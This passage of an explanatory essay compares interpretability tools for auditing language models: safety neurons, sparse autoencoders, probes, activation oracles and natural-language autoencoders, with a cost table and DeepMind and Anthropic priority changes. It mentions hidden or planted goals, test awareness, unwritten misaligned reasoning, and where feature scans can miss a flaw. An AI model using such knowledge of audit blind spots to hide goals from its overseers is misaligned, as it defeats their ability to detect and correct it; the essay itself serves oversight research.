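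Being able to read individual neurons wouldn't necessarily shorten the list of things to examine. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies about 5% of neurons as safety neurons in several models. Replacing only these neurons' activations with values from another run, a technique called patching, restored over 90% of safety performance. The safety neurons overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness need different patterns of activity. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* identifies safety neurons that make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in attention layers.

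Five percent of neurons is a far larger share than the fraction of catalogued features that researchers have used to control refusal. The tests differ, since restoring most of a model's safety training is harder than pushing it toward refusal. A concept spread over many neurons would also account for a larger share of the total than one with its own SAE feature.

### The case for a catalogue

According to the 2024 commentary *i am the golden gate bridge*, Anthropic argues for cataloguing because researchers train an SAE once per model and can then look for anything with little extra work, including things they didn't expect. Probes and oracles don't offer this, because someone has to choose the labels or the question first. Nanda and colleagues agree that SAEs are powerful for discovery. Their examples include features that track whether a model knows facts about a person, signs of planning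 ahead, and a hidden goal.

NLAs weaken the argument because they also find things without being asked. Their disadvantage is cost. For Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 numbers in each activation vector and an SAE of 65,536 features, the approximate number of multiplications needed to examine one token is:

| Method | What the auditor must choose first | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A property and labelled examples | 4,096 |
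| SAE | Nothing | 270 million |
| Activation oracle, 20-token answer | A question | 160 billion |
| NLA, 500-token description | Nothing | 4 trillion |

These estimates are for an oracle and a verbalizer assumed to be the same size as Qwen3-8B, and they exclude training and reading prompts. By this estimate, an NLA needs about 15,000 times as much arithmetic per token as the SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could still use an SAE to scan a large set of conversations for unusual activity and an NLA to describe the few tokens that stand out.

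Scanning SAE features to choose tokens for the NLA only works if the SAE has a feature that responds to the problem. In the reward-model game, the SAE had features for some of the symptoms, which would have been enough. If no feature responded to a flaw, the scan would find nothing, and the auditor would have no reason to look further.

### What two laboratories now do with features

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. By its own account, it measured progress mainly by how well SAEs reconstructed activations with few active features, which told it little about whether SAEs were useful, and it learned more from practical tasks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems with a measurable result, such as finding a planted goal. They recommend starting with prompting, steering, probes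 and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complex methods only when those fail. They see Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as support for this approach, because a direction from one pair of prompts worked best.

The team lowered the priority of SAE research but still values SAEs for suggesting explanations nobody had considered and for finding what drove a particular behavior. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team advises them to build a dataset for that purpose instead of using an SAE.

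Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and find the causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, now need investigating.

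Anthropic kept using features during that change. Its researchers used them in 2026 to check an NLA's account of the Opus 4.6 tool error, and in May they studied which of several similar features would steer a model. In June, Anthropic published work from its Fellows program on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of conversation. These projects used features to test or summarize particular behavior, which doesn't require a complete catalogue of the model's features.
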